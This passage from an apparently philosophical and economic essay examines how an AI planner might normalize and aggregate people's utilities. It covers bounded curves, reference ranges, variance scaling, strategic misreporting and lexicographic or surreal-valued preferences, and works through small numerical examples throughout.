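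Gustafsson shows that the conflict returns when the AI chooses after the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose someone tosses the coin first. If it lands heads, the AI can give Ben 300 units and Dora nothing, or give them 100 each. If it lands tails, it can give Dora 300 and Ben nothing, or again 100 each. With no uncertainty left to average over, the unequal division scores 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 and the equal one 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the AI always divides equally. Before the toss, both Ben and Dora would have wanted it to commit to the unequal division, which gave each an expected 150 units instead of 100.

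An AI could avoid this by judging whole plans from some earlier moment and sticking to the best one. Gustafsson objects that any choice of moment is arbitrary. Starting from the beginning of time would remove the arbitrariness, but people who might never have existed had no clear expectations then. Starting from each decision-maker's first choice fails if different agents face the choices after heads and after tails. That last objection doesn't apply to a single AI that was already running before the toss, though it would apply if two AIs each made one of the choices.

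### Bending the total

Bounding each person's score doesn't bound the total if the number of people can grow without limit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, therefore examines a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a bounded function to the total.

This planner can override people even if their own attitudes to risk match its curve exactly. Suppose Dora's utility for x units is now x/(x + 100), and she has 100 units. She is offered a bet on a coin toss that would leave her with 400 units on heads and 50 on tails. Her expected utility is 0.57 if she accepts and 0.50 if she refuses, so she wants to accept. Whatever she decides, the rest of the town will have 1,900 units in total if the same coin lands heads and none if it lands tails.

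| | Total if Dora refuses | Total if she accepts | Change in the planner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2,000 | 2,300 | +0.006 |
| Tails | 100 | 50 | −0.167 |

The planner refuses on her behalf because her winnings would come when the town was already well off. Everyone else is indifferent, so the refusal again violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

Kosonen proves that every curve with both a floor and a ceiling produces such cases. Suppose a gamble gives one person an equal chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of wellbeing. If the planner never preferred to refuse it, however well off everyone else was, each step up of that size would add at least as much utility as the step before, and utility would rise without limit. If the planner never preferred to accept it, however badly off everyone else was, utility would fall without limit. A planner with bounded utility must therefore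 prefer to refuse the gamble at some totals of wellbeing and to accept it at others. The person's own view of the gamble doesn't depend on the total, so the planner and the person must disagree at some totals.

Kosonen does not conclude that utility should be unbounded, partly because the main alternative, ignoring very small probabilities, violates the same principle.

### Protection against extreme claims

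The best argument for a ceiling is that it limits how much a tiny chance of a huge prize can sway a decision. In Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger promises to use magic to produce an astronomical amount of good in return for a little money. Suppose a stranger asks the AI for 100 units and promises Ben a trillion in return, and the AI thinks the promise has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The promise is worth a million units to Ben on average, which adds 1,000 points to the shared objective at his old weight of 1/1,000. Everything Ana has is worth 1 point, so the AI would take the 100 units from her if it had to.

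A ceiling of 1 prevents this, because a one-in-a-million chance can then add at most a millionth of a point, however large the prize. If Ben has a cap of 50 and already has 50 units, the promise adds nothing. On the ratio curve with k = 100, the promise is worth about a thousandth of one of his units. Kosonen points out that a bounded planner still pays something for such promises, and could lose a great deal to a stranger who kept coming back.

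Stretching Ben's scale to include the trillion units would also protect Ana, but it would cut his weight to one in a trillion. The curve keeps his first unit at 1/100 no matter what strangers promise or astronomers discover. This is an advantage for someone who worries that an unbounded utility function gives Ben either too much power or none.

The defence is much weaker when only Ben's own units are at stake. If he would gladly give up 100 of them for the stranger's promise, the ceiling protects only him, and he doesn't want the protection. A planner could reasonably stop Ben from taking long shots that put Ana at risk but still let him take them with his own share. A cap or a curve can't separate these two cases, because either one changes his utility function for every purpose.

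### Bounding goods and bads

If outcomes contain both good and bad things, the planner has to decide whether to bound them together or separately. Joint bounding subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the difference. Separate bounding applies a different curve to each and then adds the results. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. The table uses the ratio curve with k = 1 for goods and its mirror image for bads.

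| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Joint bounding ranks the larger, mixed future higher, while separate bounding ranks the smaller one higher. This is because, under separate bounding, the mixed future's tenth good comes where the curve is nearly flat, while its first bad comes where the curve is steepest. The ranking under separate bounding depends on where the ceiling is. On this curve, the two futures tie when k is 5, and the mixed one ranks higher when k is larger.

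Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate bounding more natural, but it makes the planner extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose that filling one star system with good lives gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and that a civilization spread over 10^22 stars devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to something bad. This amounts to one star system of bads, which gets more than halfway to the floor if the two curves are symmetrical. The civilization therefore achieves less than half of the possible value, even though almost everything in it is good.

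Joint bounding has the opposite defect. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly balance some larger number of galaxies of happiness, the universe containing them is worth no more than an empty one. If one small utopia around a single star is then added, the same universe counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change in the balance could make so much difference.

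Under joint bounding, a floor also makes the AI planner reckless with people who are badly off. Suppose a coin toss would raise someone from −300 to −240 on heads and lower them to −400 on tails. A person with linear utility would refuse, since they could lose 100 but gain only 60. On the logistic curve with k = 100, staying at −300 scores 0.047 and the coin toss averages 0.051, so the planner accepts it for them. Close to the floor, it would risk an enormous amount of extra suffering for an even chance of relief.

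Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the least implausible bounded view may be one that treats goods and bads separately, with a ceiling on goods but no floor under bads. However, an AI with this view would still have an unbounded utility function, because bads could lower its utility without limit.

### Where to count from

The AI must also decide what the curve applies to. Suppose Ben already owns 10,000 units when the AI begins to divide its 1,000, and the AI uses the ratio curve with k = 100. His weight starts at about one in a million if the curve applies to everything he owns, but at 1/100, ten thousand times higher, if it applies only to what the AI gives him.

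If the AI counts only what it adds, it can reject a plan that improves Ben's prospects at every level. Moorhouse and MacAskill note this problem for views that bound the difference humanity makes to the universe. Suppose Ben is equally likely to own 0, 100 or 200 units, and the AI can carry out a plan with the following effects.

| Ben owns | After the plan | Change | Score for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
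| 0 | 201 | +201 | +0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | −99 | −0.50 |
| 200 | 101 | −99 | −0.50 |

The plan replaces an equal chance of 0, 100 or 200 units with an equal chance of 1, 101 or 201. Ben prefers it, as would anyone who cared only about how much they ended up with. But the scores for the changes average −0.11, so the AI rejects it. The alternative is to count everything Ben owns, but then the AI must know his total wealth, and it gives him very little weight if he is rich.

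### A very high ceiling

Putting the ceiling far above anything the AI can provide would avoid most of these distortions. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the AI would treat gambles nearly as Ben does. For Ben and Dora, an AI using the ratio curve chooses the sure 100 units if k is less than 300 and the coin toss if k is more. If k is a million, the AI still overrides them when a gamble is only slightly better than fair. For example, it would refuse a coin toss for 200.01 units and take a sure 100 instead, but they would hardly notice the loss.

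A higher k brings back the problems the ceiling was meant to remove. With k at a million, all 1,000 units raise Ben's score by only 0.001. Keeping his first unit's weight at 1/100 would require raising the ceiling to 10,000 points. The stranger's one-in-a-million promise would then be worth about 0.01 points, and the AI would take some of Ana's last units to secure it. The AI could instead rescale the curve so that 1,000 units score exactly 1, but the results would be almost the same as if Ben's utility had not been bent.

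## Measuring each person against a chosen range of outcomes

Unlike a cap or a curve, a reference range fixes Ben's scale without changing his preferences. The AI's designers choose two outcomes, or a set with a worst and a best, and score the worse end 0 and the better end 1. His weight is still one divided by the distance between the two ends. Outcomes outside the range stay on the same straight line. If Ben's range runs from 0 to 1,000 units, 3,000 units score 3, and he is still indifferent between 500 units for certain and an even chance of 1,000. The drawback is that his total has no limit, so a stranger's promise of a trillion units, with a one-in-a-million chance of being kept, can again outweigh Ana's whole scale.

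A method that relies on preferences alone needs information about more than the two options it is comparing. Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that an observer must know how two people rank both options against other alternatives before saying that one person's preference between them is stronger than the other's. The dispute is about which alternatives to use, and that choice can reverse a decision.

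### Possible ranges

Suppose a project would raise Ana's score by 0.5 and make Ben lose 100 units. Ben's loss counts as 100 divided by his range, so the project passes if his range is more than 200 units and fails if it is less.

The range could cover only the options now available. If the AI can either accept or reject the project, Ben's range is 100 units, so his loss counts as 1. Ana's range shrinks too, so her gain also counts as 1, and the result is a tie.

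The range could also cover everything attainable. With 1,000 units to distribute, Ben's loss counts as 0.1 and the project passes. But designers can define "attainable" in several ways. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay based on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, scales each utility function from the lowest to the highest expected utility that any policy offers, where a policy is a complete plan for what an agent will do. Suppose one policy gives Ben nothing, a second gives him 1,000 units for certain, and a third gives him a one-in-a-million chance of a billion. His range is a billion units if the scale covers outcomes, but only 1,000 if it covers policies, because the second and third policies are each worth 1,000 units to him on average.

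In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) measure each person's range over a smaller set, the Pareto frontier, which contains the outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose the AI could also destroy 9,000 units that Ben already owns, to nobody's benefit. If we measure Ben's range over everything attainable, this option stretches it from 1,000 to 10,000 units and cuts his weight to a tenth. Under Gonczarowski and Segev's rule, the option has no effect because it is not on the frontier. Arrow had called the ordinary 0–1 method "extremely unsatisfactory" because such options can change its results. But if the destruction gave Ana even a tiny benefit that she could get in no other way, it could join the frontier and stretch Ben's range again. Gonczarowski and Segev also assume a finite set of alternatives, which guarantees that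 everyone has a best one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it a value of 1. Every forecast of finite amounts has such a percentile, even when the amounts have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg gamble, which has an infinite expected prize, the 99.99th percentile is only 16,384 units.

How much the exact percentile matters depends on the forecast. Suppose the amount Ben could receive follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 200. The 99th percentile is then about 1,465 units and the 99.99th about 1,744. But if his chance of being able to receive at least x units is 100/x, the 99th percentile is 10,000 units and the 99.99th is a million, so each nine added to the percentile divides his weight by ten.

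The designers could also use the same pair of outcomes for everyone, or let each person declare a range. The table shows all these methods applied to the project.

| Reference range | Ben's range in units | Ben's loss | Ana's gain | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project or no project | 100 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Same pair for everyone: 0 and 10 units | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Ben declares a ceiling of 150 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Fails |
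| 1,000 attainable units | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Passes |
| 99.99th percentile, bell curve | 1,744 | 0.06 | 0.5 | Passes |
| 99.99th percentile, long tail | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | Passes |

### What happens as AI makes more possible

If Ben's range covers everything attainable, and AI progress raises the number of attainable units from 1,000 to a million, his loss of 100 units counts as 0.0001 instead of 0.1. The most the AI would take from him to give Ana her half point rises from 500 units to 500,000. Ana's weight hardly changes, because the extra units barely improve her best attainable outcome.

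A defender of this method could say that 100 units matter little to someone who could receive a million. This reply is reasonable if Ben gets most of the million, as he would if the AI divided it between him and Ana, but much less so if the extra units go to other people or never arrive.

A forecast of progress alone reduces Ben's weight. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units today and a 10% chance of having a million later. The best policy for Ben is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 units on average. If his scale covers policies, his loss of 100 units counts for about 0.001, a hundredth of what it counted for before the forecast.

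Aziz notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that maximizing the sum of normalized utilities conflicts with resource monotonicity, the principle that extra resources should leave nobody worse off. Suppose the AI has a van and a shed to give away. Ben values the van at 6 units and the shed at 4, while Dora values each at 5. The van's normalized value is 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Dora, so maximizing the sum gives Ben the van and Dora the shed.

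Then a boat becomes available. Ben values it at 10, so his range doubles and the van now scores 0.3 for him. Dora doesn't want the boat, so her scores stay the same. The boat scores 1 for a neighbour who wants nothing else.

| | Ben | Dora | Neighbour | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Dora |
| Shed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Dora |
| Boat | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Neighbour |

Ben loses the van because the AI could have given him a boat, and he doesn't get the boat either.

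The effect is far larger on a cosmic scale. Suppose Ben values each additional galaxy full of flourishing people equally. If humanity could reach only the Milky Way, losing it would lower his score by a full point. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the same loss would lower his score by only 0.00000000005. The AI would accept that loss for any chance greater than one in ten billion of raising Ana's score by 0.5.

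The designers could prevent these shifts by fixing Ben's range permanently. If they fixed it at 1,000 units and a million later became available, the AI would still use at most 700 units, rather than almost 700,000, to prevent a flood with a 70% chance of destroying everything Ana had. This protects Ben when more units become available, but it makes his weight depend on when the designers fixed his range.

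A percentile can also move if the AI recalculates it after every improvement. Doubling everything Ben might receive would then double his range and leave his scores unchanged. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a target to "a receding oasis". They therefore tie the percentile to a fixed probability distribution, the one a much better informed observer would hold. Improvements then can't raise the standard used to measure them, but nobody now has that observer's forecast.

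### Rescaling for each decision

Following Amartya Sen, economists and philosophers call a normalization narrow if it uses only the options in the current decision, and broad if it uses the options in all decisions. A narrow method is easy to apply because the AI has the full list of options, but it can produce the cycles that count against Lockhart's rule.

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' proof, adapted to the town, the AI chooses between a park, a clinic and a market. People score them as follows on a scale that covers all three.

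| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clinic | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Market | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The three options tie. But if the AI compares only two at a time and rescales, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the comparison becomes a majority vote. The clinic beats the park by 2 to 1, the market beats the clinic by 2 to 1, and the park beats the market by 2 to 1. Some replacement always looks like an improvement, so the AI could pay for three rounds of construction and end up with the park it started with. The proof works for every narrow method of this kind, because with two options such a method can register only which one each person prefers.

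Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone who isn't indifferent to it. Suppose an AI faces two decisions. In the first, it can give Ana a flat worth 0.999 to her or give Ben 1 unit. In the second, it can give Ana a small gift worth 0.001 to her or give Ben 999 units. If the AI rescales for each decision, both are ties at 1 to 1. On a scale that covers both decisions, Ana's range is 1 and Ben's is 1,000 units, so her flat beats his single unit by 0.999 to 0.001, and his 999 units beat her small gift by the same margin. Because this scale reflects how much each decision matters to each person, the AI gives Ana the flat and Ben the 999 units, and both get nearly everything they want.

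In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues nonetheless tentatively prefer narrow methods. They use them only for moral theories whose values nobody can compare, so they deny there is any fact about which theory has more at stake. They also cite work arguing that an agent whose preferences form a cycle across different decisions need not be exploitable. These replies don't help much with Ana's flat, because even if her utility isn't comparable with Ben's, Ana and Ben can each compare one decision with the other, and the narrow method discards that information.

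### Unknown endpoints and irrelevant wishes

MacAskill and Ord took the opposite side in their article with Cotton-Barratt, where the three prefer broad methods. There, a theory's range is its average range over all the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each decision was before any evidence. If Ben's range is 10 units in nine decisions out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth, his average range is 109 units. A loss of 100 units then counts as 100/109, or about 0.92.

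Hardly anyone could calculate such a number for real life, because it requires knowing roughly where an option stands among all the options anyone might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this and reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not giving instructions for making one. That doesn't much help the designers of an AI, who need instructions. Using the AI's current beliefs about its future decisions would be easier, but people's weights would then shift whenever the AI learned something, and it could regret choices that it had foreseen regretting.

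A broad range of outcomes can also use up a person's weight on wishes that no decision will ever affect. In *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, an online discussion of how to build an AI that benefits people, Dolores proposed maximizing everyone's average utility on a bounded scale. One reader objected by describing two people who want the same things, except that one also strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars.

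Suppose Ana has a sister, Eva, who wants a flat just as Ana does but cares nine times as much about the number of stars as about the flat. Eva's range is ten times the value of a flat, so a flat scores 0.1 for her and 1 for Ana. The AI would rather give Ana an 11% chance of a flat than give Eva one for certain, even though the sisters would make the same choices about everything that anyone could actually offer them. Another participant defended this result by suggesting that Eva would be too troubled by the stars to enjoy her flat. But a utility function records what people prefer, not how happy they will be.

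Scaling over attainable outcomes solves Eva's problem as long as the AI can't affect stars. If it learned to count them and destroy one, it could grant her wish, but her weight in every other decision would fall by nine tenths.

### The same yardstick for everyone

The reader who raised the stars objection suggested setting people's scales by a basket of familiar outcomes instead of by extremes. Medical decision analysts have long done something similar. According to *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), they commonly include the decision maker's own death among the outcomes because they presume it is equally terrible for everyone. In the paper's example, a system for decisions during pregnancy, the woman's death scores 0, and the birth of a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy with no worry about disease at any stage scores 1.

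A standard pair doesn't change when AI becomes more powerful or when people acquire idle wishes. But designers must choose its size, and their choice favours one person or another. If the pair is 0 units and 10 units, Ben's weight is 1/10 and Ana's is almost exactly 1. The AI would then divide 1,000 units by giving Ana 2.3 and Ben the rest. It would take at most 7 units from Ben to remove a 70% risk of Ana losing everything. If the pair is 0 and a million units, it would take up to 700,000 units for the same purpose, if that many were available.

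Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the same difficulty for two moral theories, one that values people's average wellbeing and one that values the total. If both theories place the same value on differences in a world of one person, the total view determines almost every real decision, because the real world has billions of people. If they are matched at worlds with 10^100 people instead, the average view almost always prevails. Matching two scales at a convenient point can therefore decide in advance which theory prevails.

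Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest matching views where they already seem to agree. For example, a view with a ceiling on goods and one without can agree about how bad suffering is, which gives them a common scale. Ana and Ben make nearly the same choices between gambles over tiny fractions of a unit, so a designer could try matching them there. Both would then have a weight of 1, and Ben would get all 1,000 units.

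A standard pair of outcomes also fails for people who care little or not at all about the difference between them. Someone who regards death as only a tenth as bad as others do, relative to everything else in life, gets ten times as much weight as they do in every decision. Someone who is indifferent between the two outcomes has a range of zero.

One reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed making a dollar count the same on every utility scale, because an agent's decisions are mostly about small changes and shouldn't depend on remote extremes. The reader then suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything one owns, to allow for theories in which money has no value. Making dollars count equally also gives a rich person more weight than a poor one if utility is the logarithm of money, because a dollar then adds less utility the more money someone has. Worse, when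 the AI spends less on someone, each extra dollar adds more to their utility, so their weight falls and the AI has a reason to spend even less on them.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) builds a formal theory around a common unit of this kind. It picks one good and measures everyone's utility by the effect of adding a fixed amount of it. The scale is objective because anyone can identify this addition without knowing what people prefer. Whether equal amounts should also count equally is a moral question, as it was for the dollar in Luce and Raiffa's example of the rich and poor gamblers.

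### Declaring a range

If the designers ask people to declare their own ranges, Ben benefits from naming a low ceiling. If he claims that 150 units would satisfy him completely, his loss of 100 units counts as 0.67, which outweighs Ana's 0.5 and blocks a project that would have passed at his attainable range of 1,000. Any ceiling below 200 has the same effect. If the declaration sets only the scale of his score, and the score can go above 1, he can give his loss even more weight by declaring a lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 unit, his loss would count as 100.

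The AI could accept Ben's declared ceiling and ignore everything above it. His claim still helps him if he has 150 units when the project comes up, but it could also hurt him. If he has 1,000 units, losing 100 leaves him far above the ceiling, so the AI gives the loss no weight. And if the AI has 1,000 units to divide, he gets 150 instead of 993.

Even with honest ceilings, Ben could still cheat. Range normalization is not strategy-proof, which means people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. It fixes the distance between Ben's best and worst outcomes but lets him place everything in between wherever he likes. In the choice about the shrine, Mixed beats Build by 2.1 to 2 when everyone is honest, and Ben's true score for Mixed is 0.4. Suppose he reports 0 instead.

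| | Ana | Ben reports | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Build | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Build now wins, as Ben wanted. Chloe can't stop him by exaggerating in the other direction, because even if she scores Mixed at 1, its total is only 1.9.

Aziz points out that when a planner adds up raw utilities, a person can get every item by reporting the highest numbers for all of them. Normalization prevents this by putting everyone on the same scale. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any normalization can still reward lying unless it lets one party dictate the result or chooses options that everyone could improve on.

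The essay adds that scaling by variance, a measure of how spread out someone's utilities are, resists lying in some circumstances if people don't know one another's preferences. When Ben lies by moving Mixed to 0, his scores become more spread out, so a rule that equalizes variance would cut his weight by about 13%. In the shrine case, Mixed still wins under this rule if everyone is honest, but Ben knows the other scores, and his lie still makes Build win despite his smaller weight.

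Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who report their utilities strategically when dividing several goods. They may report any utility function that rises and never gets steeper. One possible equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their report, gives people what they would buy in a market if they all started with the same income. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium in which people don't randomize their reports gives this kind of result.

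With only one good, equal incomes buy equal amounts, so Ana and Ben would get 500 units each. They can reach this result by both claiming 500 units would satisfy them completely. Each unit up to 500 then scores 1/500 for either person. To get more, Ben would have to report a score above 1/500 for his next unit. Because his curve never gets steeper, his earlier units would have to score at least as much, and the first 500 would add up to more than 1, which the scale doesn't allow.

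Honest reports would have given Ben 993 units and Ana 7. With strategic reports, Ben gets 493 fewer units, and Ana's true utility rises by only 0.001. An AI could discourage strategic reports by observing people's choices instead of asking them, since Ben would have to keep turning down good gambles to look satisfied with 500 units.

MacAskill and colleagues treat strategic voting as a real problem for people but not for moral theories, because only people can hide what they value. An argument for normalizing moral theories therefore may not apply to people.

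### Whether equal ranges give people an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base normalization on a principle of equal say. If someone is equally confident in two moral theories, both theories should have equal influence over what that person does. Applied to a shared objective, the principle would give each person equal influence over what the AI does. Aziz lists the same idea among the common reasons for normalizing utilities and compares it to giving every voter one vote.

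Giving people equal influence doesn't require giving their scores equal ranges. Sen pointed out that a planner could treat people just as symmetrically by setting each person's worst option to 0 and scaling the scores for all their options to add up to 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds it more natural to measure from the average policy to the best, since an agent's job is to improve on acting at random. Its author doubts that the worst outcome should matter at all and worries that using it invites extortion.

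But measuring from the average gives Ana far more weight than Ben. If every division of the 1,000 units is equally likely, Ben averages 500, and his weight is 1/500. Ana averages 0.999, only 0.001 below her best, so her weight is 1,000. Her gain from the project would count as 500 and Ben's loss as 0.2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this scaling because it favours anyone for whom most outcomes are close to the best and a few are terrible.

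A person's influence on a decision can be measured by their distance from indifference. Their utilities for two options are the coordinates of a point on a graph. People who are indifferent lie on the diagonal, where the coordinates are equal, and have no influence. The further a person's point is from the diagonal, the more say they have. The same idea works with any finite number of options. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variances. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, it equals half the person's range, so equal say means equal ranges.

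Their other argument, from voting theory, is based on how much a theory would gain, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in someone's confidence in it. Under their assumptions, equalizing this gain across theories also leads to equal variances. They tentatively prefer variance because both arguments support it. Range normalization depends only on the extremes, so it gives a great deal of influence to absolutist views that put almost every option at the top or the bottom.

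Variance can also give Ben a finite weight when his utility has no limit, provided that very large amounts are unlikely enough. This works for the bell curve of amounts he might receive, but not for the long-tailed forecast, whose variance is infinite. It also requires a probability for every outcome, while a range requires only two endpoints. If every division of the 1,000 units is equally likely, Ana's gain from the project counts for about 22 and Ben's loss for about 0.35. Ana's gain counts for so much because she is satisfied under almost every division, so her utility hardly varies.

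Variance has a technical weakness too. If the same policy appears on the AI's list twice under different names, the average and the variance change, but the best and worst values stay the same. Variance can also depend on whether the AI distinguishes two situations that differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the exact colour of a distant star. For these reasons, *Intertheoretic utility comparison* concludes that the simple 0–1 method has the best formal properties, though it is hard to justify.

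Baker objects to the principle of equal say itself. He imagines someone with equal confidence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises everyone to take it easy. It seems obvious that this person should put far more effort into helping the poor than into bowling, but normalization gives Dudeism an equal say. Broad scaling only partly answers this objection. It allows one decision to matter more than another under the same theory, but it still gives a theory on which little is at stake as much overall influence as one on which a great deal is.

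Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an objection like Sepielli's, that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so if little is at stake according to a theory, a decision maker should accept that. But people like Ana and Ben do have a claim to fair treatment, and it might be unfair to let someone with extremely strong preferences determine the town's decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a planner could equalize ranges for the sake of fairness even while believing that some people's preferences are stronger than others'.

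However, what people have at stake still matters when treating them fairly. Suppose Ana would hardly mind losing her flat, while Ben would go hungry if he lost his income. Their choices between gambles might look the same as before, since we can't use such choices to compare one person's stakes with another's. A planner who knew about Ben's hunger from other evidence would have a reason to give him more than an equal say, regardless of how much more he could imagine wanting.

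## Values that rank above everything else

Caps, curves and reference ranges all start from a utility function. Chloe doesn't have one, because her refusal to accept any risk to the shrine violates the continuity axiom. Her preferences can still satisfy the other axioms. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner developed a version of expected utility theory without continuity.

### An ordered list of utilities

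Hausner proved that such a person has an ordered list of utilities instead of a single one (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*). Of two gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher expected value for the first utility on the list. Each later utility matters only if the expected values of all the earlier ones are exactly equal. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

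Chloe's list has two entries, the chance that the shrine survives and her expected comfort. She ranks these options from top to bottom:

| Option | Shrine survives | Expected comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Cold house, shrine safe | 1 | 0 |
| Warm house, one-in-a-million risk to the shrine | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Half-warm house, same risk | 0.999999 | 0.5 |

A list can have more than two entries, and Nakamura notes that Hausner's axioms allow infinitely many. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the levels by sorting a person's preferences between pairs of outcomes into classes. Roughly, two improvements belong to the same class if a big enough chance of one can make up for losing the other.

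Shakerinava and his co-authors study a simple case with a single "infinitely bad" outcome, meant to represent a safety disaster. Any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. They prove that two numbers are then enough to rank gambles: the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected utility of everything else. In their model, nothing else matters once the disaster has happened, but Chloe would still rather be warm than cold after losing the shrine.

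The numbers on a list are even less fixed than those in an ordinary utility function. Chloe's preferences stay the same if we multiply either entry by a positive number, or if we add any multiple of the shrine entry to the comfort entry. Suppose we replace her comfort with comfort plus five times the shrine's chance of survival. Her ranking doesn't change, because she consults the comfort entry only when the shrine's chances are equal. But the width of the entry's range grows from 1 to 6. So normalizing her comfort requires measuring its range with the shrine's fate held fixed.

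Ben's unbounded utility is a different problem from Chloe's. If he valued the shrine at a billion units, a billion and one units would make up for losing it, but no number of units would compensate Chloe. Ben's range becomes finite if the AI has only 1,000 units to give, whereas Chloe's problem remains however little the AI controls, as long as its choices affect the chance that the shrine survives.

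### Infinite numbers that behave

Another way to represent Chloe is to keep a single utility and let it be infinite. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. These include all the ordinary numbers along with infinite ones such as ω (omega), which is larger than every ordinary number but still follows the familiar rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more, and ω − ω is 0. The usual symbol ∞ wouldn't work here, because half of ∞ is still ∞.

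Chen and Rubio's examples include three coin tosses that all give an infinite prize on heads. On tails, the first gives 10,000, the second gives nothing, and the third takes away 10,000. All three have the same expected utility if the prize is valued at ∞, but valuing it at ω ranks the first toss highest and the third lowest.

Suppose saving the shrine is worth ω to Chloe and a warm house is worth 1. She now has a cold house and a safe shrine, which is worth ω. A gamble gives her the warm house and the shrine with probability 1 − p, and neither with probability p. She is indifferent when

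(1 − p)(ω + 1) = ω, so p = 1/(ω + 1)

This p is infinitesimal, meaning it is above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Chen and Rubio can therefore keep a version of the continuity axiom by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. They defend such probabilities with the example of Rene, who is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize. She would rather have it than not, but she wouldn't pay any amount for it, however small. Their theorem covers only a finite set of gambles.

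Surreal numbers make it possible to add Chloe's utility to other people's, but the result depends entirely on her weight. If everyone has a weight of 1, a one-in-a-trillion risk to the shrine counts as ω divided by a trillion, which is more than anything Ana and Ben could gain. Baker raises this objection to moral theories with infinite stakes and adds that lists of utilities have the same problem. Opposed infinite stakes do have a definite sum. If a neighbour, Farid, wants the shrine gone as strongly as Chloe wants it to stay, their utilities cancel and ordinary interests decide the result, but if a second person joins Chloe, the ordinary interests of a billion others cannot change it.

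Range normalization has nearly the opposite effect. Chloe's range is ω + 1, so her weight is 1/(ω + 1). The shrine scores ω/(ω + 1), just short of 1, and her comfort scores an infinitesimal amount that can only break ties.

### A large number in place of a tier

A designer who doesn't want to program an AI with surreal numbers could use a large ordinary number M and score Chloe as

(M × site + comfort)/(M + 1)

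where site is 1 if the shrine survives and 0 if it doesn't, and comfort runs from 0 to 1. Her scale again runs from 0 to 1, as everyone else's does.

| M | Saving the shrine | Full comfort | A 1% risk to the shrine | Risk the score accepts for full comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | up to 11% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00999 | up to 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.00999999 | up to 0.0001% |

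With M at 999, Chloe has a full say about the shrine and almost none about anything else. Heating her house completely counts as much as giving Ben one more of the AI's 1,000 units. Two people who would each gain 0.5 from the shrine's removal can outvote her, 1 to 0.999. She would accept no risk to the shrine, but the AI would take a 1% risk of destroying it in order to give Ben ten more units, which add 0.01 to his score.

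Raising M hardly helps with any of this. It makes the score match Chloe's own preferences better, since the AI would take smaller and smaller risks with the shrine for the sake of her comfort. But her whole scale is still worth only 1 point, so the shrine can never count for more than 1 point against other people. Raising M from 999 to a million adds less than 0.001 to the shrine's weight and divides her comfort's weight by a thousand.

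The AI can also act against Chloe's wishes when nobody else is involved. With M at 999, it would heat her house at a 0.05% risk to the shrine, because the comfort adds 0.001 and the risk subtracts only half as much. Chloe would refuse that risk, so the AI's choice violates the ex ante Pareto principle. The same happens for any finite M if the risk is small enough.

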